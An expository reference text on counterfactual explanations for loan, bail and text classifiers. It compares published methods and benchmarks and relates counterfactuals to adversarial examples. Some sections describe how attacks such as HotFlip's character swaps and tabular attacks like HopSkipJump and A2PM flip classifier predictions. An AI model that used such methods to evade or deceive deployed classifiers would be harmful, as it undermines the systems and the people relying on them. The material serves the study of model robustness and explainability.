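In the tests of CounterFlowNet, CCHVAE changed over 90% of the numeric features on every dataset, so its explanations would be very long. PPCEF's plausibility score partly reflects its design, because it searches using a normalizing flow, a network that estimates how common a record is, and the benchmark measures plausibility with the same kind of network. Furman is also a co-author of PPCEF.

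The benchmark also covers methods that give everyone the same advice, which could help an auditor describe a model as a whole. AReS, which looks for a single fixed change, worked for only 17% of people on the Adult dataset. Two methods that fix the direction of the change but let its size vary produced valid changes nearly all the time.

Even with a common set-up, the ranking of methods depends on the measure. Brughmans and colleagues compared the simplest version of NICE with Google's What-If Tool, which also returns the nearest record but divides numeric changes by the standard deviation instead of the range. Each beat the other under its own distance measure. For random forests, DiCE's counterfactuals were the least plausible of the ten methods' when judged by distance to the five nearest real records. Under another measure, based on autoencoders, DiCE beat the version of NICE that aims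 for few changes.

Whether a feature is encoded as categorical or numeric can also change which counterfactual is nearest under the usual distance for mixed data. If the lender stored our applicant's loan count as a category, closing two loans would add 1 to the distance instead of 0.2, and a raise of 20,000 would look much easier by comparison. Brughmans and colleagues treat Adult as 5 categorical and 9 numeric features, Samoilescu and colleagues as 8 and 4, and Jiang and colleagues as 7 and 6. The number of bins has a similar effect on CounterFlowNet, where more bins gave more plausible records but larger changes on Adult.

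Different papers use the name "DiCE" for a gradient search, a random search, a genetic search or a lookup among training records. In the table for Adult, two of these have validity of 99.9% and 33.9%, a wider gap than between most methods with different names.

An auditor doesn't have to rely on any of these rankings, because a single query shows whether a counterfactual is valid. It is probably best to choose the distance and the rules first, then run several methods on the same applicant and keep the nearest valid counterfactual that follows the rules.

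## Counterfactuals for text classifiers

Text counterfactuals change the words of a document instead of the fields of a record. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications* (2014), Martens and Provost explained a document's class by finding words whose removal would change that class. Fernández-Loría and colleagues, who extend this search method to loan applicants, call it the first framework for explaining decisions with counterfactuals. Russell also says Martens and Provost were the first to use the idea on websites.

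The data came from a firm that helps advertisers keep their adverts off web pages with adult content. It covered 25,706 pages, half of them adult, with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. A linear model classified 96.2% of the test pages correctly, but the firm's staff still had to be able to tell a customer why the model had blocked a particular page.

### Removing words until the class changes

Suppose a similar filter blocks pages about gambling. It adds 0.9 for "casino", 0.6 for "bonus", 0.4 for "poker" and 0.3 for "welcome", subtracts 0.2 for "weather", and blocks any page that scores more than 0.9. A page with all five words scores 2.0.

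| Words removed | Score | Blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Yes |
| casino | 1.1 | Yes |
| bonus | 1.4 | Yes |
| casino, bonus | 0.5 | No |
| casino, poker | 0.7 | No |
| casino, welcome | 0.8 | No |
| bonus, poker | 1.0 | Yes |
| bonus, poker, welcome | 0.7 | No |

Martens and Provost's search first removes each word by itself. Removing "casino" lowers the score most, so the search next removes "casino" together with each other word. Three of these pairs unblock the page. The search skips any larger set that contains one of those pairs, because the extra words would be unnecessary. It then goes back to "bonus", the next most promising word, and finds that removing "bonus", "poker" and "welcome" together also unblocks the page.

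All four explanations are minimal, but one is longer than the others. Martens and Provost prove that the first explanation found for a linear model has the fewest possible words, but a shorter one may exist for other models. Martens and Provost tried to find shorter explanations by exchanging words, but this improved fewer than 1% of them and took up to two hours per explanation.

On one real page with 89 different words, removing "searches", "nude", "domain" and "adult" was enough to change the classification. Finding a four-word set by removing one word at a time, trying every remaining word at each step, takes about 350 calls to the model (89 + 88 + 87 + 86). Testing every set of up to four words would take about 2.6 million.

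With a limit of 30 words, the search explained 84% of the linear model's classifications. The shortest explanation had 15 words on average, and the search took about three seconds. For a non-linear model, it explained 82% with an average of 11 words, but took almost three minutes because that model was slower to run. Pages without a short explanation often contained too much evidence for their class. One page was still classified as "adult" until the search had removed 35 words.

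The explanations varied so much that no general list of suspicious words could replace them. The explanations for 100 pages contained 810 different words, some of them Spanish. Even the 2,000 highest-weighted words were not enough to explain half of the pages.

Some explanations also exposed labeling errors. The model seemed to have misclassified several pages as adult, but the words in their explanations left little doubt that the human label was wrong. For adult pages that the model had missed, Martens and Provost searched for the words that had outweighed the evidence of adult content. One such page was classified as adult after "policy", "gear", "found" and "blog" were removed. The search found explanations for all 46 missed pages, which gives developers a list of weights to check.

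### Why text is both easier and harder than a table

Words, like the named columns of a table, suit counterfactuals because people can read them. Text also has a natural way to remove a feature, since deleting every occurrence of a word sets its count to zero. For a loan amount, by contrast, Fernández-Loría and colleagues had to choose a replacement value, such as the average. Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual by deleting the words and running the model again.

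But removing words shows only which words the model relied on, not which words could replace them to change the classification. Finding replacements means searching far more options. A 20-word sentence has 20 words to remove, but with Martens and Provost's vocabulary, there are about 1.5 million ways to replace one word and about a trillion ways to replace two. In the earlier example of ten categorical features with five values each, there were only 40 ways to change one feature.

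Distance is also harder to define. Replacing "good" with "terrific" and replacing "good" with "bad" both change one word, but only the second reverses the meaning. Some researchers count the words that an edit inserts, deletes or replaces. Others use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists. Inserting "not" is a tiny change by the first measure, and the second measure depends on which language model the researcher chooses.

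Edits can also break the grammar. Odd phrasing such as "this was a movie" may affect the output of a model that uses word order, though a model that only counts words cannot detect it. An explanation might then reflect how the model handles garbled text rather than ordinary sentences. Such text is similar to the implausible records in earlier sections, but it is harder to prevent because no short list of constraints can capture the rules of English.

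### Ranking word swaps with a gradient

Testing 1.5 million swaps one by one would take 1.5 million calls to the model. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) instead estimates the effect of every swap from a single gradient. This requires a neural network and access to its internals.

The network represents each position in the text as a one-hot list with an entry for every word in the vocabulary. The gradient shows how quickly the model's loss, its error on a given label, would grow if an entry in the list rose slightly. This works even for entries that are 0. Replacing word a with word b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

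(gradient for b) − (gradient for a)

Suppose a model classifies "this was a good movie" as positive, and the gradients of the loss for "positive" at the fourth word are −0.5 for "good", −0.1 for "fine" and 1.2 for "bad". Replacing "good" with "fine" should then add 0.4 to the loss, and replacing it with "bad" should add 1.7, so the method would pick "bad".

In the loan example, gradient search failed because it moved to records with 1.6 loans. HotFlip uses the gradient only to rank whole-word swaps, so every candidate consists of real words. The ranking is approximate because a swap is a large change and the gradient is reliable only for tiny ones. To make several swaps, HotFlip applies the best ones, recalculates the gradient for each new text, and keeps the most promising versions.

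Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the method for attacks, mainly on a news classifier that reads individual characters. When they changed "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto, the model's prediction went from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%. The attack succeeded on 98% of the test articles. The changes barely affected human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% on the original articles to 85.7% on the altered ones.

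The same calculation can produce explanations. An attacker looks for the swap that most increases the loss for the correct label, and someone explaining a prediction looks for the one that most reduces the loss for the wanted label. With two classes and a correct prediction, these are the same swap. The difference lies in which swaps are allowed. Changing "good" to "bad" is useless as an attack because the model *should* change its answer, but it is a perfectly good explanation of why the model called the review positive. (The next section takes up whether this difference separates the two fields.)

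Preserving the meaning proved very restrictive. For a model that takes whole words as input, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between similar words of the same part of speech, and excluded common words such as "the". One or two swaps changed the model's classification of only 41 sentences, or 2% of those it had classified correctly. One was from a negative review that called "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film, where they replaced "good" with "terrific".

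### Training an editor

Choosing replacement words one at a time often produces awkward sentences. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, use a language model to write the replacements. They start with T5, which is trained to fill gaps in text, and work in two stages.

In the first stage, the method blanks out the words with the largest gradients in a training text and puts the text's label in front. T5 learns to restore the missing words, and learns which phrases go with which label. In the second stage, the method puts the *wanted* label in front of the text to be explained and again blanks out the words with the largest gradients. T5 generates 15 ways to fill the gaps, and the classifier being explained scores each one. A binary search looks for the smallest share of blanked words that changes the prediction. If no version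 succeeds, the method edits the three best again, for up to three rounds.

| Task | Edits that changed the prediction | Size of edit, as a share of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup posts: six topics | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Reading comprehension: multiple choice | 91.5% | 33.1% |

Both stages contributed to these results. For film reviews, the edits grew from 17.3% to 25.7% of the words when Ross and colleagues blanked out random words instead of those with large gradients, and to 36.0% when they skipped the training. Nearly all the edits still changed the prediction, because a search that rewrites enough of a text will eventually succeed. A high success rate is therefore weak evidence that a method works well unless the edits are also small.

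Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits to 76 reviews with those of people who had rewritten the same reviews to reverse their meaning. The edits were similar in size, 17.9% for MiCE and 14.9% for people, but MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people changed. MiCE aims to change the model's prediction rather than the review's meaning, so the low overlap isn't a failure.

That difference revealed a flaw in the film-review model. In one review, MiCE made the prediction negative by changing the rating from 7/10 to 4/10, even though the rest of the text was full of praise. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 reviews for which an edit of at most 5% had been enough to change the prediction. Ratings were among the words that MiCE replaced or inserted far more often than expected. When a review includes a rating, the model may ignore the rest of the text. A human editor would be less likely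 to expose this, because changing the rating alone doesn't make a review negative.

Some of the changes in a MiCE edit may be unnecessary, so the edit is not guaranteed to be minimal in Martens and Provost's sense. The search stops at the first edit that changes the classifier's prediction and takes about 15 seconds per review. Undoing each change in turn and rerunning the classifier would remove some of the unnecessary changes, but the resulting text might be ungrammatical.

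Ross and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Yang and colleagues for financial text. It changes a single word, using lists of opposites that experts compiled for each label. These lists keep the edits short and grammatical, but someone has to write new ones for every task.

### Language models that write counterfactuals for other models

A large language model can write a counterfactual without special training when given a text and asked for a small edit that changes its label. In *iFlip*, Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026) tested how often this works when the classifier is a separate model, BERT. They compared a single attempt with a method that returns failed edits to the language model with feedback until an edit succeeds or the attempts run out. In the version below, the feedback is the language model's own written criticism of its failed edit. They measured similarity by comparing numerical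 representations of the original and edited texts, with identical texts scoring 1.

| Task, with Llama 3.3 70B as the writer | One attempt: changed prediction | One attempt: similarity | With feedback: changed prediction | With feedback: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92.4% | 0.87 | 99.6% | 0.90 |
| News topics | 41.6% | 0.71 | 90.0% | 0.53 |
| Logic of sentence pairs, first sentence edited | 40.2% | 0.90 | 56.6% | 0.82 |
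| Logic of sentence pairs, second sentence edited | 53.4% | 0.93 | 68.0% | 0.86 |

In the sentence-pair task, BERT decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither.

A single attempt is reliable only for film reviews, where changing a few opinion words is often enough. When a smaller model, OLMo2-7B, generated the edits, a single attempt worked for only 58.5% of the reviews. Repeated attempts help a great deal because the method can test each edit on BERT and stop when one works.

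According to the paper, feedback raised the success rate by an average of 78.8% compared with three earlier methods, and lowered similarity by only 4.95%. Similarity fell much more for news articles. With Qwen3-32B as the writer, it dropped from 0.86 to 0.54, while the success rate rose from 16.4% to 73.2%. Turning a sports story into a business story probably requires rewriting most of it, and the result reveals little about which words the classifier relied on. In a user study, people preferred the explanations written with feedback, but the study involved only three people and ten news articles.

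### Asking a model to explain its own answers

Someone using a chatbot might ask what would have changed its answer. The reply is a prediction about the model's behaviour, and it can be wrong. To check it, the user has to give the model the changed text in a new conversation that doesn't include its earlier answer.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this check on seven language models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They avoided measuring distance between texts by writing small tables as sentences. In one task, the model read a person's age and education and predicted whether they earned more than $50,000. The other two tasks concerned house prices and heart disease. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible records, so Mayne and colleagues could ask a model about all of them and find the true nearest counterfactual.

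They first asked the models only for a change that would reverse the prediction, and then, in separate conversations, for the *smallest* such change.

| Average over the seven models | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the prediction (income task) | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Matched a nearest counterfactual (all tasks) | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When the models weren't asked for small changes, they gave extreme answers. To bring a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data 46% of the time, one with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This reverses the prediction, but the owner learns almost nothing about the cutoff. In the heart-disease task, o3's answers overshot the nearest counterfactual by an average of half the largest possible distance. When asked for the smallest change, o3 succeeded only about 40% of the time, though its successful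 answers overshot by only 1–2%.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. Random variation in the models' answers explains little, because with Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the failed counterfactuals for income still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because o3 always identified the nearest of four records in a separate test. They then read 30 of the reasoning texts that a version of DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering. In these texts, the model never explicitly tried to predict its own answer to the changed record, and it wrote about the prediction as if it came from some other model. Instructions to make such predictions raised the success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the predictions were often wrong.

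These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the tasks had only two to four features, and ordinary text is much harder. A user who needs a reliable answer can treat the model's reply as a suggestion, test it in a new conversation, and try smaller or larger changes as needed.

Training can somewhat improve the counterfactuals that language models write. In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four small language models write several counterfactuals for their own answers in seven languages. They scored each one for whether it changed the answer and how little it altered the text, then trained the models to prefer the best over the worst. Averaged over models and languages, the success rate rose by 12.55% relative to the untrained models, and similarity to the original text rose by 3.13%.

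Failures remain common after training. Gemma3-4B's success rate rose from 62% to 68% on identifying a sentence's topic and from 53% to 60% on Bible verses. Qwen3-4B's success rate on Chinese topic sentences fell from 81% to 72%, though its edits became smaller. Because the same model classifies the text and explains the result, training it to explain may also change how it classifies. A bank that had already approved a model would have to test it again after such training.

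Another way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps someone else predict the model's behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-3.5, standing in for the user, tried to predict another GPT-3.5 model's answers to altered questions. It did this with and without that model's step-by-step explanation of its original answer, and it could decline to guess. On one set of questions, the explanations raised the share of correct predictions from 37% to 62%, but they also raised the share of questions on which it guessed from 51% to 90%. When it did guess, its accuracy was 73% without explanations and 74% with them. On a second set, that accuracy fell from 77% to 76%. GPT-3.5 is an old model and a poor substitute for a person, but a fluent explanation could likewise make a loan officer more willing to predict a model's decisions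 without making those predictions more accurate.

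## Counterfactuals and adversarial examples compared on bail and credit data

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, HotFlip changed one letter in a news story, which switched a classifier's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech". Most of the research concerns images. Well-known cases include a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier classified as a rifle, and a sticker that makes a classifier output the label "toaster".

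Attackers look for an input that is close to the original but gets a different output. Minimizing Wachter and colleagues' objective is the same kind of search, applied to a refused applicant. People who study attacks treat the result as a fault in the model, but those who study explanations would give it to the applicant as an account of the decision.

### Three accounts of the difference

Wachter and colleagues call an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name". They give two reasons why adversarial images explain little. Attackers usually measure distance in a way that favours tiny changes to many pixels over larger changes to a few. The altered images also fall outside the range of real images, so they don't describe a possible world.

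Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool a classifier, which is as short as an explanation can be, but it tells a person nothing. Some altered images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so they are clearly possible. Browne and Swift conclude that searching for a counterfactual is formally the same as searching for an adversarial example, and that the difference lies in what the features mean. A loan applicant knows what income is, but nobody can make sense of a decision that depended on the redness of one pixel.

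Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, doubts that counterfactuals and adversarial examples differ only in meaning. If they did, he argues, people attacking models of tabular data would use existing counterfactual methods, but they develop new ones. This is weak evidence, because researchers have many reasons to publish a new method. He also points out that some methods produce sensible counterfactuals for images directly from pixels. A later example is *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023), which turns attacks on image classifiers into explanations by passing them through a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. Browne and Swift could reply that the generator supplies the missing meaning.

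Freiesleben instead defines the two by their results:

- A counterfactual gets a different output from the original, and no other input that does so is nearer. (This is what earlier sections call a nearest counterfactual.)
- An adversarial example gets a different output, lies within some chosen distance of the original, and the new output is *wrong*.

A counterfactual's new output can be right or wrong.

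### A classifier that is never wrong

Freiesleben supports his definition with a thought experiment about an image classifier that correctly classifies every image that has a correct label. Starting from a handwritten 3, we can still search for the nearest image that the classifier labels a 9, and the one we find will really look like a 9. That image is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because its label is correct. A perfect classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same thing.

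The same holds for a perfect lender, which approves exactly the people who would repay. If it tells our applicant that it would have approved her with one open loan instead of three, then someone with that record would repay.

This argument doesn't refute Browne and Swift, who compare the searches. The search is identical in both cases, and whether its result is an error depends on facts the search never uses. But the argument does explain the word swaps in the previous section, where a model should change its answer when "good" becomes "bad" but not when it becomes "terrific".

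However, the definition doesn't separate the two fields. In one film review full of praise, MiCE changed only the rating. Most readers would probably still call the edited review positive, so it is an adversarial example, but it was also one of the most useful explanations in that study. Someone who uses counterfactuals to find a model's faults is looking for adversarial examples.

The same search usually produces noise for images and sensible advice for loans. Freiesleben suggests this is because training images cover only a tiny part of all possible pixel combinations and images of different classes lie far apart, so the nearest image with a different output is likely to be one on which the model is unreliable. He expects models to do better on unfamiliar records in tabular data, because there are fewer features and they depend on each other in simpler ways.

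He doesn't test this, and some evidence from earlier sections suggests otherwise. Without a plausibility rule, all of Parmentier and Vidal's nearest counterfactuals for the Credit data were outliers, and a forest's decisions about outliers are fairly arbitrary. Many counterfactuals for credit models may therefore be unrecognised adversarial examples.

Freiesleben considers nearness the less important of his two conditions. He requires counterfactuals to be as near as possible because unnecessary changes mislead people. If a counterfactual changes an applicant's sex as well as her debts, when changing her debts alone would have been enough, she will wrongly conclude that her sex counted against her. An adversarial example only has to be near enough, and attackers may prefer one that is well past the cutoff because it is more likely to fool other models. In practice, the condition doesn't separate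 counterfactual methods from attacks well, because many attacks also look for the nearest input and many of the counterfactual methods in this reference don't guarantee finding it.

### Two invented pets

Freiesleben gives the example of an online loan application with fields for age, salary, capital, open loans and number of pets. The bank's system refuses an applicant. One counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan with €5,000 more salary and one fewer open loan. She could also get it by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check. In his view, that would be an adversarial example.

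Suppose our invented lender also gives one point per pet. Our applicant has no pets and a score of −2, so two pets would get her approved, and so would closing two loans. Assume that she would currently default, that pets make no difference to this, and that she would repay if she had fewer loans or an income of 50,000. Here are four ways she could get the loan:

| What she does | Is the new record true? | Would she now repay? | Adversarial example under Freiesleben's definition? |
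|---|---|---|---|
| Closes two loans | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gets two pets | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invents two pets | No | No | Yes |
| Claims an income of 50,000 | No | No | No |

The definition identifies errors by the model, whether or not the applicant lied. It treats real and invented pets the same way because the lender's model receives the same record in both cases and is wrong to approve it. Claiming a false income of 50,000 is fraud, but the definition excludes it because someone who really earned that much would repay. The model is right to approve such a record, even though the record misstates the applicant's income.

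These problems need different remedies. The lender can detect the false income by asking for payslips. Asking for proof of the pets would stop only the applicant who invents them, so the lender should remove pets from the model.

The second row matters most for explanations because an honest applicant could end up there by following the lender's advice. A counterfactual that recommends two pets does well on validity, distance and actionability, but it gets her a loan that she can't repay, and those three measures don't detect this problem. Ustun and colleagues gave a similar warning about actions that change a prediction without improving the ability to repay.

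### Whether a hypothetical borrower would repay

The table depends on whether the applicant would repay in each case, which no lender knows. If she would have repaid all along, the original refusal was the mistake. Approving her with two invented pets would then be correct, and her record would not be an adversarial example.

People can tell what digit an altered handwritten image shows, but they can't tell from a loan record whether the person would repay. The lender observes repayment only for people it lends to, and a counterfactual record usually doesn't describe a real person. The same problem arises with bail, since a court can't observe whether a detained defendant would have appeared for trial.

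Browne and Swift say that loan and bail decisions have no ground truth outside the algorithm, because its output determines what happens to the person. That is true of the decision but too strong for the prediction behind it, since whether an approved borrower repays can prove the model wrong.

Even with good data, a record has no single true label, because people with the same record can have different outcomes. Suppose 100 borrowers share a record and 80 of them repay. A lender that accepts a default risk of up to 23% is right to approve the record, although 20 of the borrowers will default. A decision to approve or reject is therefore wrong only if the default risk for people with that record falls on the other side of the lender's cutoff. A lender can estimate that risk from similar past borrowers, but there will be few of them if the record is unusual.

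Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often expensive or unknown, and suggests using causes instead. On this approach, an adversarial example is a small change to a causally irrelevant feature that unjustly alters the prediction. A lender wouldn't need to know whether our applicant would repay, only that getting pets doesn't make people repay. He thinks such partial causal knowledge may often be enough, though a full causal model is very hard to build.

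The two tests can disagree. Suppose pet owners repay more often because people with settled lives are more likely to keep pets. The model is then right, on average, to approve people with two pets, so their record is not an adversarial example by the test of true labels. But getting pets wouldn't make our applicant's life more settled, so the change is still adversarial by the causal test. Freiesleben describes a theory by Ilyas and colleagues that many adversarial images arise in a similar way, because classifiers learn patterns that predict the label but that people don't use and attackers can easily alter.

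The causal test seems more useful for explanations, because an applicant who asks what to do next wants to know whether a change would improve her prospects, not whether people who already have that record tend to repay.

### The same step for a linear score

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, left definitions aside and compared the calculations. They took a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the weights. Let m be the applicant's shortfall, the target score minus the current one, and let δ be the change to the record. With squared Euclidean distance, and with λ on the distance, Wachter and colleagues' objective becomes

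(w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖²

At the minimum, the derivative is zero:

(w·δ − m)·w + λδ = 0

So δ must be a multiple of w. Writing δ = k·w gives k·(λ + ‖w‖²) = m, where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The counterfactual step is therefore

δ = m·w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, looks for the smallest change that reaches the cutoff, a score of 0. The shortest route to a flat boundary is at right angles to it, which is the direction of w. To make up the whole shortfall, the step must be

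δ = m·w / ‖w‖²

For a non-linear model, DeepFool takes this step on a linear approximation, makes a new approximation at the new point, and repeats until the output changes.

If the counterfactual search also has a target of 0, the two formulas differ only in λ. Suppose the weights are 3 and 4, so ‖w‖² is 25, and the applicant is 10 points short.

| Method | Change to the two features | Points gained |
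|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, λ = 25 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |
| Counterfactual, λ = 25/24 | (1.152, 1.536) | 9.6 |
| Counterfactual, λ = 0.1 | (1.195, 1.594) | 9.96 |
| DeepFool | (1.2, 1.6) | 10 |

Both methods always move in the same direction, but the counterfactual step is too short for any positive λ. The two agree only in the limit as λ approaches 0. This is the same shortfall as in the first section, where the suggested income never quite reached the cutoff. (The paper describes raising λ until the score reaches the target, but with λ on the distance, it has to be lowered.)

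The second row uses the value from the preprint, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), which mistakenly states that the methods agree exactly when λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1). The preprint's algebra drops a factor of 1/λ, and an applicant who followed the resulting advice would still be 0.4 points short. The preprint also notes that its best λ can be negative, which would make the search favor moving further away. The published version restores the missing factor and gives the correct limit.

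Pawelczyk and colleagues also compare the counterfactual step with an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which minimises the squared distance plus c times a penalty that falls to zero once the output changes. They derive the step c·w, which matches DeepFool's if c = m/‖w‖², or 0.4 in the example. But any larger c leads to the same step. With c = 1, their formula gives (3, 4), although the penalty is already zero at (1.2, 1.6) and going further would only add distance. The attack can therefore reach the cutoff exactly, while the squared penalty in the counterfactual objective always leaves the step short of the cutoff.

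The gap between the counterfactual and DeepFool steps is proportional to m, so the two are closest for applicants who only just missed approval.

### The comparison on three datasets

Pawelczyk and colleagues then ran the methods on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, and searched for changes that would turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one.

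The comparison covers two families of methods. The gradient family consists of Wachter and colleagues' method, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack. The other family consists of CCHVAE (a counterfactual method from the earlier benchmark) and NAE (an attack, short for "natural adversarial example"). Both compress a record with an autoencoder and look for a nearby compressed record that the model classifies differently.

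The table shows the average rank correlation between the changes two methods made to the same record. A correlation of 1 means both methods put the features in the same order, from largest increase to largest decrease, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The last column covers pairs with one method from each family.

| Data and model | Wachter and DeepFool | Wachter and Carlini-Wagner | CCHVAE and NAE | Across families |
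|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

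All but one of the correlations within a family are between 0.90 and 1.00, while those across families range from 0.44 to 0.86. How a method searches therefore predicts its answer better than whether it was designed to explain a model or attack it. The study doesn't report how well the two counterfactual methods, CCHVAE and Wachter and colleagues' method, agree. But Wachter and colleagues' method gives results close to DeepFool's, and DeepFool's correlation with CCHVAE is only 0.57 to 0.80, so the agreement between the two counterfactual methods is probably about as loose.

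For logistic regression, the correlation within the gradient family should be exactly 1 according to the formulas above, because every step is a positive multiple of w whatever the value of λ. The measured 0.88 to 0.95 is probably lower because the optimisers only approximate the solution and the Carlini-Wagner attack keeps every value between 0 and 1. CCHVAE and NAE agree partly because Pawelczyk and colleagues gave both methods the same autoencoder to make the comparison fair, although NAE normally trains its own kind of generator. They also prove that, with a shared autoencoder, the two objectives are identical if every feature can change.

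The experiment also can't resolve the disagreement over definitions, because any record returned by an attack counted as an adversarial example, without a check on whether the model misclassified it. The models misclassified 15% to 29% of people in the original data, so they presumably also misclassified some of the changed records, whether those came from counterfactual methods or attacks.

Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers trick their own models when they issue counterfactual explanations. The correlations can't show whether they do. A lender that advises people to close loans and one that advises them to get pets could both use a method whose results match DeepFool's perfectly, but only the second would be tricking its own model.

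### Euclidean distance and changeable features

The study used Euclidean distance for every method and let every feature change, including age and race. Both choices make the methods more similar than they would be in practice.

Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that their formulas can easily include this division, but adding up absolute changes instead of squared ones also changes the answer. With weights of 3 and 4 and a shortfall of 10, the nearest counterfactual then changes only the second feature, by 2.5, because each unit of change to that feature gains more points. The explanation would mention only that feature, although the attack, which uses squared changes, would change both.

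Rank correlation does not always show this difference. Both (0, 2.5) and (1.2, 1.6) change the second feature more than the first, so their rank correlation is 1.

Pawelczyk and colleagues point out that fixed features are easier to include because both methods can calculate the step from the remaining features. If the first feature can't change, both give (0, 2.5) as λ approaches 0. But an applicant would fix the features she can't change, while an attacker would fix those he can't misreport without the lender noticing, and these would rarely be the same.

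### What a yes/no feature does to the formula

Suppose the second feature is a yes/no value that is currently 0. DeepFool's step would raise it to 1.6, which no record can contain. The only legal choices are 0 and 1:

- If it stays at 0, the first feature must supply all 10 points. The step is (3.33, 0), with a length of 3.33.
- If it becomes 1, it supplies 4 points and the first feature must supply the other 6. The step is (2, 1), with a length of 2.24.

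The nearest legal counterfactual is therefore (2, 1). Capping DeepFool's second value at 1 doesn't produce this answer, because (1.2, 1) gains only 7.6 points. DeepFool changed the second feature more, while the legal counterfactual changes the first more, so the rank correlation between the two sets of changes is −1.

An attacker who had to submit a valid record would also choose (2, 1), so the purpose of the search makes no difference here. The formula that Pawelczyk and colleagues used to prove the equivalence fails because it assumes that every feature can take any value.

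The invented lender (without the points for pets) shows what that assumption does to a whole record. Put income and loans on a scale from 0 to 1, using the earlier ranges of 100,000 and 10. DeepFool would then change our applicant's record as follows:

| Feature | Now | After DeepFool's step |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 | 39,709 |
| Open loans | 3 | 2.03 |
| Salaried | 0 | 0.01 |
| Self-employed | 1 | 1 |
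| Unemployed | 0 | −0.01 |
| Past default | 0 | −0.02 |

The new score is 0, so the model would approve her. But she can't have fewer than zero defaults, and if the record is rounded to two loans, self-employment and no defaults, the score drops to −0.03 and the model would refuse her. The nearest valid record by the same distance measure has two loans and an income of 40,000.

Pawelczyk and colleagues may have compared many records like this one. They one-hot encoded the categories and scaled all data to between 0 and 1, but they don't describe turning fractional entries back into legal categories or report how many of the changed records were legal. Their code for the two counterfactual methods builds on an existing library, which may include such a step, but they mention nothing similar for the attacks. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that the searches behave alike when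 they can change every number freely, but much weaker evidence about the answers a refused applicant could use or the records an attacker could enter in a form with a fixed menu of jobs.

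## Attacks on credit models that keep the data valid

Attacks built for images can change a model's prediction with records that could not exist. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*. They attacked a boosted-tree model that detects intrusions in network traffic from two numbers and two categories. HopSkipJump, an attack that needs only the model's decisions, changed the prediction for 81.8% of 1,000 records. But the one-hot entries for one category, which should be 0 or 1, reached as high as 247,739. A tree that splits such an entry at 0.5 treats 247,739 the same as 1, so nothing in the model kept the entries near 0 or 1.

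Silva and colleagues also ran a version that, after the attack, rounds whole-number features and keeps only the largest entry in each category. This made the categories valid, but the attack then changed only 42.9% of predictions.

That lower figure still understated the model's weakness. A2PM, an attack that keeps numbers within the ranges of real records and uses only category combinations found in them, changed 89.2% of predictions. It took less than a fifth of a second, while HopSkipJump took more than three minutes. The same study scores robustness from 0 to 100, discounting unrealistic records. In the worst case, the model scored 73 ("robust") against the original attacks, which were designed for images, and 13 ("not robust") against attacks suited to tables.

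### What image attacks assume

A pixel can take any value in its range, whatever the other pixels do. An image attack can therefore try every record within a small distance of the original. Loan data don't allow this. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, list four kinds of rule that an altered record must obey:

- some features can't change, such as a date of birth;
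- numbers have upper and lower limits;
- each feature has a type, such as whole number or category;
- features depend on each other, as when total debt equals mortgage debt plus card debt.

The rules use a small language of arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". A rule can also include the person's original values, which allows rules such as "age may not fall".

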